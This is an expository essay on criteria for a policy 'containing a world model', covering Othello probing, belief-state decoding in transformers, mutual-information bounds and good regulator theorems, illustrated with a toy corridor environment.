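The best-known search for a world model by probing uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network to predict legal moves from the list of moves so far. The network received only a code for each square played, with no rules and no picture of the board.

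After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded every game with one particular opening move. The new copy made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time, so memorizing whole games can't explain its success.

They then trained decoders to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear decoders misclassified at least 20.4% of squares when applied to the trained network and about 27% when applied to an untrained one. Decoders with one hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7% for the trained network, but still about 25% for the untrained one. Adding the hidden layer therefore helped little unless the network had been trained.

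To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a square and adjusted the activations step by step until the decoder output a different disc there. Then they let the network finish its computation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position (illegal moves predicted or legal ones missed), against 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors per board, against 2.59. This is stronger evidence than decoding accuracy, which would be just as high if the rest of the network did not use the board.

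Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same trained network but labeled discs by player instead of color. A disc was "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear decoders classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% with the black and white labels. The researchers could also change a disc by adding a fixed direction to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, about as few as the more elaborate edits.

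Arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. Write c = 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and p = 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is "mine" when c × p = 1. A linear decoder that can read both "mine" and p still can't work out the colour, because that requires multiplying them, much as in the coin-toss example. A decoder with a hidden layer can approximate the multiplication. A linear decoder used only on Black's turns could also read the colours, since "mine" then always means black.

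So on the second view with linear decoders, the same network contained the board under one description but not under another. Simplicity depends on the description of the environment as well as on the decoder. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network, and give the example of a unit that holds the square of the distance between two objects. Such a unit would represent squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly, and squared distance may be the more natural quantity for computing gravity.

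A defender of the view could reply that "mine" and "yours" are not arbitrary labels. The same rules apply to both players, so which moves are legal depends on which discs belong to the player moving, not on their colour. This is convincing for Othello, but Nanda and colleagues recognized these labels as the sensible choice in hindsight. A definition would need to specify in advance which descriptions it allows. Otherwise, people could look at the activations first and then describe the environment to match.

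Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often identifies the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. But editing the network's internal board late in the game still changes the moves as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The researchers suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, some of which don't need the whole board.

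The basic finding has held up in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that an unsupervised method recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, and that the models learned very similar board features.

### Decoding what a network believes

In Othello, the list of moves determines the board exactly, but in many environments observations leave the state uncertain. A policy can then at best assign a probability to each possible state, and these probabilities together are called a belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tried to decode these probabilities.

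One of their examples is a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. It has three hidden states, according to which of these comes next. An observer who has seen nothing gives each state a probability of 1/3. After seeing a 0, the observer should think it twice as likely to have been the fixed 0 as the random digit, so the fixed 1 comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next digit is a 1, the observer knows that a random digit follows. In general, if the row vector η holds the current beliefs and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting the symbol x while moving from each state to each other state, the new beliefs are

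η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where 1 is a column of ones, so the division makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Different beliefs can imply the same prediction about the next digit. An observer who has seen nothing and one who has seen 0 and then 1 both give 0 and 1 equal probability. But the second observer also knows that the digit after that will be a 0. Someone who only predicts the next digit still needs this distinction, because it will affect their prediction one step later.

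Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in current language models, on processes like this. In one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern. A linear decoder recovered the same pattern from the network's final layer, where it had emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the decoder mapped everything to one central point.

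A second process emits two random digits followed by a third that depends on whether they match. The distances between the decoded beliefs agreed closely with the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) and poorly with the differences in next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). So the network kept distinctions that were not needed to predict the next digit. No single layer held these beliefs in linear form, so the decoder had to read all the layers together.

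Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six ordinary open language models. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 processes, 30 of which they had designed for the study. They chose processes that the models could learn to predict well from the sequence alone. In the last quarter of each sequence, they fitted a linear decoder to predict belief states from the activations at 1,000 positions and tested it on the other 4,000. Only the test on new positions is informative, because the main model has 4,096 activations per layer at each position, enough for a linear function to fit 1,000 training examples perfectly even if the labels were random. On the new positions, the best layers had an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while shuffled and random beliefs gave very low values.

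Balcells and colleagues also edited the part of the activations that the decoder reads. Targeted edits left the predictions about as good as before, but inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse. In most cases, separate decoders trained to predict the next symbol from the activations did better than the model's own output. This supports the claim that activations can contain knowledge that doesn't show in behaviour, although these decoders were trained on the true probabilities, so some of the improvement may come from their training.

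A network can succeed without representing beliefs in this form. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen parameters that predicts the process with the matching digits perfectly, even though a linear decoder can't read the beliefs from it. It might still be true that every successful network produced by ordinary training has linearly decodable beliefs.

### The present state and the rules of change

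The Othello board and the belief states both describe the current state, but a world model has to predict what will happen next. *General agents contain world models* makes the same distinction, and cites the Othello study as an example of using "world model" for a representation of the state alone.

In the corridor, a decoder can read the exact position from the memory of a policy that stores only its last observation, but the policy need not contain any information about how likely a move is to succeed.

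Decoding the next state instead of the present one does not fix this, because the decoder can supply the dynamics itself. Suppose the policy stores its position as five numbers, with a 1 for the position it occupies and a 0 for each of the others. A linear decoder can use the corridor's transition probabilities as its weights. Given the centre position and a planned move left, it outputs a probability of 0.8 that the policy will be one step further left and 0.2 that it will be in the same place. This is exactly right, although all the information about the dynamics is in the decoder. Restricting decoders to linear functions therefore does not prevent the problem. Hewitt and Liang's test would detect it, because the same decoder could fit random transition probabilities equally well.

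The rules themselves don't vary within a single corridor, where the chance that a move left succeeds is always 0.8. A decoder that ignores the policy and always answers 0.8 makes no errors, so the usable information about this probability is zero for every policy, even the planner policy. To measure whether a policy contains the rules, one has to build policies for many environments with different rules, train a decoder on some of the policies, and test it on the rest.

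Research on belief states provides some indirect evidence about rules. To keep accurate beliefs over a long sequence, a network must do something equivalent to applying the update formula with the right matrices. Balcells and colleagues compared processes from the same family with different parameters and found that decoders transferred better between processes whose true beliefs were more alike. This suggests that the activations reflect each process's particular rules. However, the transfer was better than the similarity of the beliefs could explain, so the activations must also contain information common to the whole family.

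A decoder can recover the beliefs without recovering the matrices. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) sets out that the probability of any future sequence is the belief vector multiplied by the matrices for the symbols in that sequence, and decoding the beliefs recovers only the vector. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their networks have a mechanism for updating beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes one, in which attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, builds up the beliefs. These networks do not act on the process they observe, but a policy's world model must also cover the effects of the policy's actions.

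The Othello network has something closer to a rule for how moves change the board. Nanda and colleagues could decode which discs the latest move had flipped, and subtracting this feature for one disc changed the predicted moves roughly as expected. This surprised them, because a transformer works out the board from the list of moves in a fixed number of layers, rather than updating a stored board after every move. The network therefore behaves as if it had such a rule, but no one has shown that it contains a function that takes any board and any move and returns the next board.

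### What a decoder finds in the four policies

For a fair test, suppose each corridor has its own probability that a move left succeeds and its own probability that a move right succeeds, each anywhere between 0 and 1. We build all four policies for each corridor. For each kind of policy, we train a linear decoder on some corridors and test it on others.

The decoder reads both probabilities from the planner policy without error, because the policy stores them as numbers. It does the same for the idle-model policy.

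The simplest kind of decoder, a linear one, can read a good model from the table policy if the policy's list includes the bets on fifty attempts from the first view. In the original corridor, the optimal first move for the bets on moving left is "right" in forty entries and "left" in ten. Dividing the number of "right" entries by fifty gives 0.8. This is a linear function of the table, and its error is less than 0.02 in any corridor. If the list contains only the original goal of reaching an end and returning, the entry shows only which probability is larger. When all values are equally likely, knowing which is larger explains a third of the variation in each probability.

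The entangled policy discards its candidate models but keeps its record of past moves. With ten tries in each direction, the decoder can estimate each direction's probability of success by dividing the number of successes by ten. For a true probability of 0.8, the typical error is about 0.13, and it shrinks as the record grows. So someone who searched the memory would find a usable estimate. Flint could fairly object that the decoder computed this estimate from raw data and the policy never did. Pimentel and colleagues raised this problem, and it arises here even with a linear decoder.

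On this view, all four policies therefore contain a fairly accurate model when the list of goals and the record are long. Their decoders would still differ somewhat in description length, because a decoder for the planner policy only has to copy two numbers, while one for the table has to add up a hundred entries. But the idle-model policy would tie with the planner policy for the shortest decoder, even though its model has no effect on its actions.

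An edit like those in the Othello experiments would distinguish the two policies. Changing the stored 0.8 to 0.1 makes the planner policy go right, while the idle-model policy still goes left. However, a definition that requires such an edit to change the policy's action depends on how the policy uses its internal states, not only on what a decoder can read from them. Reading the two probabilities also doesn't show whether a policy contains a planner, since the idle-model policy has both numbers and never plans.

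## Third view: the policy carries information about its environment

The third view concerns how many bits of information the policy carries about its environment, in whatever form. The answer does not depend on which decoders one permits or how one describes the environment, as it does on the second view.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

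H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a random string of five binary digits has 5 bits. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess. Write H(X | A) for the average uncertainty about X that remains once someone knows A. The mutual information between them is the reduction:

I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X | A).

On the third view, a policy contains k bits of a world model if the mutual information between the policy and the relevant facts about its environment is k bits. The mutual information is zero exactly when the policy and those facts are independent.

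This definition is graded, so an imperfect model counts for fewer bits. It doesn't require choosing a class of decoders, because mutual information measures what an unlimited decoder could extract. It also doesn't depend on how the state is labeled. In Othello, anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" and "yours" into black and white without loss, so the network carries the same number of bits about the turn and the board together under either description.

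A policy computes its actions from its internals, so by the data-processing inequality, the internals must have at least as much mutual information with the environment as the actions do. Any lower bound that a theorem places on the information in the actions therefore also applies to the internals.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

An early theorem of this kind comes from control theory. Touchette and Lloyd first stated it in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), they compare controllers that respond to a system's state with controllers that ignore it, such as a hand brake. They trace the general idea to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary device that lowers the entropy of a gas by using information about the positions and velocities of its particles.

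Let X be the initial state of the environment, A the policy's action and Y the state that follows. A blind policy chooses A independently of X, while a sighted policy lets A depend on X. The policy's task is to make the final state predictable, and its success is the reduction in entropy, ΔH = H(X) − H(Y). The theorem is

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A),

where ΔH_blind is the largest reduction that any blind policy could achieve from any distribution of initial states. If a policy does better than this, its actions must carry at least the difference in bits about the initial state.

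The blind term deals with one of Flint's counterexamples, a nuclear bomb. The explosion leaves the bomb's surroundings in much the same condition whatever they were like before, which is a large reduction in entropy. But a blind policy could detonate the bomb, so the theorem doesn't imply that the bomb has any information about its surroundings.

The proof treats a sighted policy as a collection of blind ones. Consider only the occasions on which the policy takes a particular action a. On those occasions it does what a blind policy that always takes a would do, except that the initial states follow the distribution of X given a. The reduction in entropy on those occasions is therefore at most ΔH_blind. Averaging over the actions gives

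H(X | A) − H(Y | A) ≤ ΔH_blind.

Adding I(X; A) to both sides turns H(X | A) into H(X). Since H(Y) is at least as large as H(Y | A), the theorem follows.

### A guessing game

Suppose a computer secretly picks a random string of five binary digits, and a player enters a string of their own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

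A blind player can do no better than to always enter the same string, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 in two cases out of 32, and its entropy falls from 5 bits to about 4.94. Now suppose the player sees some of the computer's digits, copies them, and fills the remaining places with 1s.

| Digits seen | Strings matched, out of 32 | Entropy left (bits) | Least information the theorem implies (bits) |
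|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.94 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.85 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.11 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.83 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 | 4 |

The values in the last column are well below the number of digits seen, which is the information that the player's entries carry. The theorem is weak here because ΔH_blind is 1 bit. If the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, a blind player who entered 11111 would always get 00000 and remove the 1 bit of uncertainty. An observer can get a better bound by changing the initial distribution. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, a player who sees the first four digits always matches them and removes 4 bits, so the theorem implies that the player's entries carry at least 3 bits of information.

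The inequality would be false if it compared the sighted policy with blind policies that face the same initial distribution. Suppose a wrong guess makes the computer output a random string other than 00000, and the player knows that the computer has picked one of two equally likely strings. A blind player is right half the time, which leaves 3.48 bits of entropy. A player who sees a digit on which the two strings differ is always right, which leaves no entropy, so one bit of information has removed 3.48 bits.

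Information also does not guarantee success. A player who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each never matches the computer's string. The output keeps its full 5 bits of entropy, which is worse than the best blind player achieves, even though the player's entries carry 5 bits of information about the string. In an environment that ignores the policy's actions, information does not help at all. The theorem shows that information is necessary for a certain level of success, but a necessary condition is not enough to define containment.

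### From predictability to goals

Few goals consist of making the world predictable, but simply replacing the reduction in entropy with the gain in expected reward makes the theorem useless. A blind policy that may choose its initial state can pick the combination of state and action with the largest gain. No policy can do better, however much it observes, because its expected gain is an average over such combinations. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with suggesting, in 2013, another way to extend the theorem to more general cost functions.

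A version from 2026 measures how far the outcomes are from a goal. The goal is a probability distribution g over outcomes, and a policy's loss is the average, over initial states x, of

Σ g(y) log₂( g(y) / P(y | x) ),

where P(y | x) is the probability that the policy brings about outcome y from state x. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If the goal is a single outcome, it is simply −log₂ of the probability of reaching it. The result is that if a policy has zero loss, I(X; A) is at least the loss of the best blind policy from the same initial distribution.

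To see why, suppose a blind policy replaces the perfect one and takes each action as often overall as the perfect policy does. By the data-processing inequality, the outcomes of the two policies differ by no more than their choices of action do. The average difference in their choices, measured in the same way, is I(X; A). The blind policy's loss is therefore at most I(X; A), so the best blind policy's loss is a lower bound on I(X; A). For an imperfect policy, this lower bound is smaller by an amount that goes to zero as the policy's loss does.

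Suppose the goal in the original guessing game is to get 00000 every time. The best blind player enters one of the other 31 strings at random, and the loss is (31/32) × log₂ 31, or about 4.80 bits. A player who always gets 00000 must therefore have at least that much information, whereas Touchette and Lloyd's theorem implies a minimum of only 4 bits. A player can succeed with exactly (31/32) × log₂ 31 bits by copying every string except 00000 and entering one of the other 31 at random when the string is 00000.

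### The information in an optimal policy

These theorems cover a single step and concern the environment's current state. A world model must also describe the environment's dynamics. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, therefore calculate how much information an optimal policy carries about an environment's transition probabilities.

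Their environment has n states and m actions. An observer who knows nothing about its dynamics starts with a uniform prior, which treats every possible list of transition probabilities as equally likely. Each state has a reward, and the rewards are not all the same. The policy sees the current state, has no memory and chooses deterministically, so it amounts to one action for each state and there are m^n possible policies. The observer then learns which of these policies earns the most reward. Harwood and colleagues prove that the mutual information between the environment and this policy is exactly

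I(environment; optimal policy) = n log₂ m.

The result holds whatever the rewards are, as long as they depend only on the state. It also makes no difference whether the policy maximizes the long-run average reward, a discounted sum, or the total over a fixed number of steps. (If there is only one step, every state must have some chance of being the starting state.)

The central step of the proof is to swap the effects of actions. Suppose always moving left is optimal in an environment with two actions, left and right. If we swap the effects of the two actions in every state, always moving right leads to the same states with the same probabilities as always moving left did before. It earns the same reward, so it is now the optimal policy. If two policies differ in only one state, we only need to swap the actions' effects in that state. The swap is reversible and preserves volume in the space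 of possible environments, so the environments where one policy is optimal have the same volume as those where the other is.

Some environments have several optimal policies, and these ties could make the count wrong. Harwood and colleagues show that the difference in value between two policies is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For each pair of policies, they also construct an environment in which one does better, so the function isn't zero everywhere and ties occupy no volume. Ignoring ties, the m^n policies divide the space of environments into m^n equal parts. Learning which policy is optimal narrows the possibilities to one part, which provides log₂(m^n) = n log₂ m bits of information.

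### Five bits and a full model

An environment with five states and two actions, like the corridor, has 32 possible policies, so the optimal one carries 5 bits. The environment also has ten probability distributions over the next state, one for each combination of state and action. Each distribution has four free numbers, because the fifth probability follows from the others. Writing down all 40 numbers at 8 bits each takes 320 bits, 64 times what the policy carries. Using 16 bits each doubles the total to 640 bits but doesn't change what the policy carries.

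A policy can therefore be optimal for a single reward without containing a full model. A table with one optimal action for each state is enough, and it needs only 5 bits. Finding the right table may well require much more knowledge of the environment, but the policy doesn't have to retain that knowledge.

The 5 bits record which action is better in each state, not the value of any transition probability. If all actions had the same effects, every policy would be optimal, and the shared transition probabilities could take any values. Learning an optimal policy for one reward therefore never rules out any value of a particular transition probability, although it makes some values more likely than others. For example, if two success probabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, learning that the first is larger raises its expected value from 1/2 to 2/3. This is consistent with the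 earlier theorem that a myopic agent's behaviour reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability.

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper behind the first view, concludes that general agents do need a predictive model. The two results don't conflict, because this one applies only to agents that succeed at many goals.

The bets from the first view show the difference. Suppose the chance that a move left succeeds is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An optimal policy's switch point in the bets on fifty attempts then carries about 5.7 bits of information about that chance. Each doubling of the number of attempts adds about one more bit, with no upper limit. A full model becomes necessary as the goals become more varied, which supports the agent structure problem's emphasis on a wide range of situations.

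The n log₂ m result applies only to exactly optimal policies. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a policy must carry to perform within δ of the best, and list random policies, memory and hidden states as further extensions. The answer for nearly optimal policies may depend heavily on how one measures performance. Suppose a policy must choose between two routes whose chances of success are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Always taking the first route succeeds half the time on average, while taking the better route succeeds two thirds of the time. So a policy with no information about its environment achieves three quarters of the best possible average, although in some environments it almost always fails.

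### Encrypted, unused and expected information

The most serious objection is that mutual information ignores form entirely. For any reversible function f and any internal state M,

I(environment; f(M)) = I(environment; M).

If someone encrypts the planner policy's two numbers with a fixed key, the encrypted version carries just as much information about the corridor. On this view, it therefore counts as the same amount of model, even if the policy can't decrypt it. Whether anything can use the information is irrelevant for the same reason that the labels in Othello are. V-information avoids this problem by limiting the decoder, but then one has to choose the limit.

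One qualification to the objection is that an encrypted model counts in full only if the key is fixed or the policy holds it too. Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, gives the example of a one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length. A policy that stored only the encrypted message would carry zero bits of information about the original. If it also stored the key, it would carry all of the original's information, although neither stored item carries any by itself.

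Another objection is that mutual information includes information that the policy never uses. A policy that records everything it observes and then acts at random could carry a lot of information about its environment. One could count only the information in the policy's actions, as the theorems above do, but then policies that behave alike would again be judged the same, which was the main objection to the first view. Even information in the actions may be useless, as it is for the player who enters the opposite of every digit.

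The amount of information also depends on the prior. Harwood and colleagues extend their result to any prior that relabeling the actions leaves unchanged, but other priors can give different answers. Suppose a policy has to choose the more reliable of two directions in a corridor. If each direction is better in half of all corridors, the correct choice carries 1 bit. If left is better in 90% of them, it carries 0.47 bits on average, and if left is always better, it carries none. The policy in any one corridor could be the same in all three cases.

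Mutual information is a property of a range of environments and their corresponding policies, not of a single policy in a single known environment. Harwood and colleagues would like to prove a similar result in algorithmic information theory, which measures information by program length and can therefore apply to a single object.

They reply to the objection about form by describing their result as a lower bound on how much information an implicit world model must contain. They make no claim about how the policy stores it. This is a good defense of the theorem. The examples of encrypted and unused information show that carrying information isn't sufficient for having a model, but it may still be necessary, and a necessary condition can be useful. For example, if a policy with five states and two actions can store only 4 bits about its environment, it can follow at most 16 of the 32 possible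 rules, so it can be optimal in at most half of all environments. But the third view still fails as a definition of containment, because a definition also has to exclude systems that carry the information without having a model.

### The verdict on the four policies

Imagine many corridors, each with two success probabilities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each corridor has its own version of each of the four policies. The goals are the bets on fifty attempts at each kind of move, and the planner policy stores each probability to 8 bits.

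The planner policy then carries 16 bits about its corridor. The table policy carries about 11.3 bits, 5.7 for each switch point, however many entries it uses to store them. If the list contained only the original goal of reaching an end and returning, the table would carry one bit recording the better direction.

The entangled policy's information is in its record of past moves. Ten tries in each direction carry only about 2.5 bits in total, less than the table policy's choices contain. Since the policy can't act on information it doesn't have, a record this short can't reproduce those choices in every corridor. To carry 11.3 bits, the record needs about 6,000 tries in each direction. With more than about 150,000 in each direction, it would carry more than the planner policy's 16 bits. On this view, a policy with a long enough list of raw observations contains more of a world model than one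 that has computed and rounded the two probabilities.

The idle-model policy carries 16 bits, the same as the planner policy, if its table was calculated from the two numbers in its memory. Deleting those numbers would reduce the total to 11.3 bits without changing any of its actions. If we count only the information in the actions, all four policies carry 11.3 bits when they behave alike.

Under the third view, a policy also gets no credit for planning. The planner policy uses the same procedure for comparing routes in every corridor, so the procedure carries no information about which corridor the policy is in. Without the procedure, the policy would still carry 16 bits.

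## Fourth view: the model is a separable part with a narrow interface

Wentworth requires the world model to be a subsystem, a part of the policy that interacts with everything else only through a fixed set of inputs and outputs, its interface. This is more specific than counting bits, which doesn't depend on where the information lies or what the policy does with it. The world model takes in observations, probably updating itself, and answers queries from another subsystem, the search process. The search process takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves the goal or scores well on it.

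Wentworth leaves open how the search works, but warns against equating it with listing every possible action and evaluating each one. He is vaguer about the world model, and says the form of the queries is still wide open. He also expects goals to contain pointers into the model. In the corridor, a planner can use the goal "reach either end" only if the goal refers to whatever represents the two ends in the model. The two parts therefore share an encoding of positions, and anyone who changed it in the model would have to rewrite the goals as well.

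### Markov blankets

Wentworth expresses the separation with a Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off the inside of a part from the outside. Let W be the contents of the part, U everything outside it and B the messages that cross the interface. B is a Markov blanket if W and U give no further information about each other to someone who already knows B:

I(W; U | B) = 0.

The left side is the conditional mutual information, the mutual information that remains on average once B is known. In the approximate version, it can be at most ε, a small number called the leakage.

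The condition needs two additions to serve as a definition. First, it has to cover a range of situations. In a single corridor with a single goal, the variables inside a deterministic policy may stay constant, and constant variables have no mutual information, so every part of the policy would pass. Second, it has to limit the size of the interface, because if B includes a full copy of W, the leakage is zero for any part. A usable definition would therefore include two numbers, the leakage and the width of the interface in bits.

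A commenter under Wentworth's post asked whether the parts must be separate in space, so that one could physically cut the system along the boundary. A computer can use the same memory cells for a model at one moment and for a plan at the next. The formula allows this if W and U specify times as well as locations.

### What a small leak permits

Suppose one corridor in a thousand has a hole at the left end. The world model stores a bit for whether there is a hole, but its interface outputs only the two probabilities of success. A stray connection runs directly from the bit to the policy's actions and makes the policy go right whenever there is a hole. In corridors where the policy would otherwise go left, the action reveals the bit exactly, so the leakage is the entropy of the bit, about 0.0114 bits.

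Because mutual information is an average, a small leak can carry a decisive signal if the signal is rarely needed. If the stray connection carried the same 0.0114 bits about a fair coin toss, the rest of the policy could guess the toss correctly only about 56% of the time. But in a corridor with a hole, the connection decides whether the policy succeeds, and the action provides log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of information about the hole. A definition meant for policies that must succeed in every environment should therefore limit the leakage in each situation separately.

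Small leaks can also add up. A part that leaks 0.0114 bits of new information at every step can leak 11.4 bits in a thousand steps, about as much as the table policy's choices carry about its corridor when its list includes the bets on fifty attempts. The limit should apply to the policy's whole history, since a part that seems to leak almost nothing at each step could transmit an entire model over time.

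### What the good regulator theorem shows

A theorem supporting this view would have to show that success requires such a part. The oldest candidate is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They consider a system in state S, a regulator that responds with an action R, and an outcome Z that depends only on S and R. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible.

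Suppose the weather is cold half the time and mild otherwise. A room is comfortable in mild weather, but in cold weather it is comfortable only if the regulator turns on a heater. If the regulator turns it on in 70% of cold spells, the room is cold 15% of the time, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.61 bits. Turning it on in every cold spell lowers the entropy to zero. In general, if a regulator responds to the same state with actions that lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by shifting probability towards the outcome that is already more common. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each state.

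An optimal regulator may choose at random between actions with the same outcome, such as turning on either of two identical heaters. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex. The simplest optimal regulators always respond to the same state with the same action, so the action R is a function of the state S. This makes them "models" of the system in Conant and Ashby's sense, but the two concede that some equally successful regulators are not models even by this definition.

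*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that a good regulator may ignore the state and always do the same thing, and that it would not be sensible to call this a model. Low entropy is also a poor measure of success, since a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F achieves low entropy. The theorem also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) removes that assumption and shows that when the regulator sees only some data about the system, its action depends only on the posterior, the probabilities of the system's possible states given the data. But the post stresses that all these theorems are about behaviour, and that the regulator need not compute the posterior internally.

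In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues accept this limit and prove a theorem about interpretation instead. They consider deterministic systems and call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, the agent and its environment stay within a set of good states forever. They assign each internal state of the agent a set of environment states, which an observer can treat as the agent's belief about which state the environment is in. For every good regulator, an observer can choose these sets so that they change consistently as the agent acts and receives observations, and so that the agent always "believes" its goal is satisfied.

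The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has one internal state, to which the theorem assigns the unchanging belief that the environment is somewhere in the good set and will stay there. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial. They also say the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system, so their theorem can't establish that the model is a separate part of the policy.

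### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth adds a premise about the regulator's internals. The regulator receives early data X about the system and must store what it needs in a memory M. Later it receives a second input T, which determines its task, and chooses an action using only M and T. The memory is then a narrow interface between the regulator's past and its future. The theorem has four conditions:

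- The regulator maximizes expected utility.
- The data arrive before the task, so the regulator has to keep what it will need.
- The memory holds as little information as optimal performance allows.
- If two possible sets of data imply different posteriors, the optimal action differs for at least one possible task.

The memory therefore corresponds one-to-one with the posterior. Two sets of data leave the same memory exactly when they imply the same posterior.

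For example, suppose a policy observes ten attempts to move left in a corridor, where the chance of success is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After k successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (k + 1)/12. The policy then chooses between one more attempt to move left and a lottery with a stated chance of winning. If the lottery's chance is always 0.55, the policy only needs to remember whether it saw at least six successes, so its memory needs two states.

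Now suppose there are ten possible lotteries, with chances halfway between neighbouring values of (k + 1)/12. Any two values of k require different choices in at least one lottery, so the memory must distinguish all eleven values. It doesn't need to record the order of the successes, so the smallest sufficient memory has only eleven states, although there are 1,024 possible records of ten attempts.

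The proof follows the same two steps. If two sets of data imply the same posterior, every task has the same best action under both, so a memory that distinguished them would hold unnecessary information. Wentworth assumes for simplicity that the best action is always unique. If they imply different posteriors, some task requires different actions, and a policy with the same memory in both cases would choose the wrong action in one of them.

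Wentworth's theorem is the closest existing result to what the fourth view needs, because it shows what an internal component must contain. One limitation is that the theorem assumes a narrow interface, with everything passing through M, so it doesn't show that a successful policy will develop one.

Second, a one-to-one correspondence does not determine the memory's format. In the example, the memory could store k, or it could store a small look-up table with ten entries, one for each lottery, recording whether to take it. There are eleven possible lists of entries, one for each value of k, so the table satisfies the theorem equally well. The memory must contain enough information to recover the posterior, but it does not have to be usable for answering queries about what would happen after a move.

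### Near-optimal policies and larger memories

If the memory is larger than necessary, only half of the conclusion holds. Different posteriors must still correspond to different memory states, but the same posterior may correspond to several. For example, a policy that stores the complete record of ten attempts, in order, is still optimal. Its memory determines the posterior but isn't equivalent to it, so a raw record meets the requirement as well as a calculated model does.

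A nearly optimal policy can fail to distinguish posteriors that are close together. Suppose a policy treats five and six successes alike and takes the lottery whose chance of winning lies between the chances implied by those two counts. After six successes, this lowers its chance of winning by about 0.04. Six successes occur in one case in eleven, and the mistake affects one lottery in ten, so the average loss is about 0.0004.

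*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for suboptimal policies. Suppose moving left succeeds with probability 0.8 and moving right with probability 0.6 in one corridor, and these probabilities are swapped in another. The policy isn't told which corridor it is in. At some point it must choose a direction from the centre, and by then discounting for delay leaves 90% of the original value. Choosing the worse direction therefore lowers the expected value by 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

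If the policy comes within 0.02 of the best possible value in both corridors, it can choose wrongly at most 0.02/0.18, or about 11%, of the time in either. It must go left at least 89% of the time in the first corridor and at most 11% in the second. The same memory gives the same action probabilities, so its memories in the two corridors must differ. More precisely, some set of memory states must be at least 78 percentage points more likely in one corridor than in the other. In general, the difference is at least

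1 − η₁ − η₂,

where η₁ and η₂ are the largest possible chances of a wrong choice in the two environments. When not every good policy is certain to reach the decision, these limits are looser. In the corridors, the guarantee disappears once the policy's shortfall reaches 0.09.

The theorem makes no assumption about how the policy turns its history into memory, so it doesn't require a separate record of which corridor the policy is in. Yamin and colleagues add that the theorem doesn't imply that the memory contains the transition probabilities. They obtain an approximate model of those probabilities from the stronger assumption that the memory is good enough to estimate the value of every action for extra goals that test predictions one step ahead. Two histories that leave the same memory must then imply similar predictions, since one estimate can't be close to two very different values.

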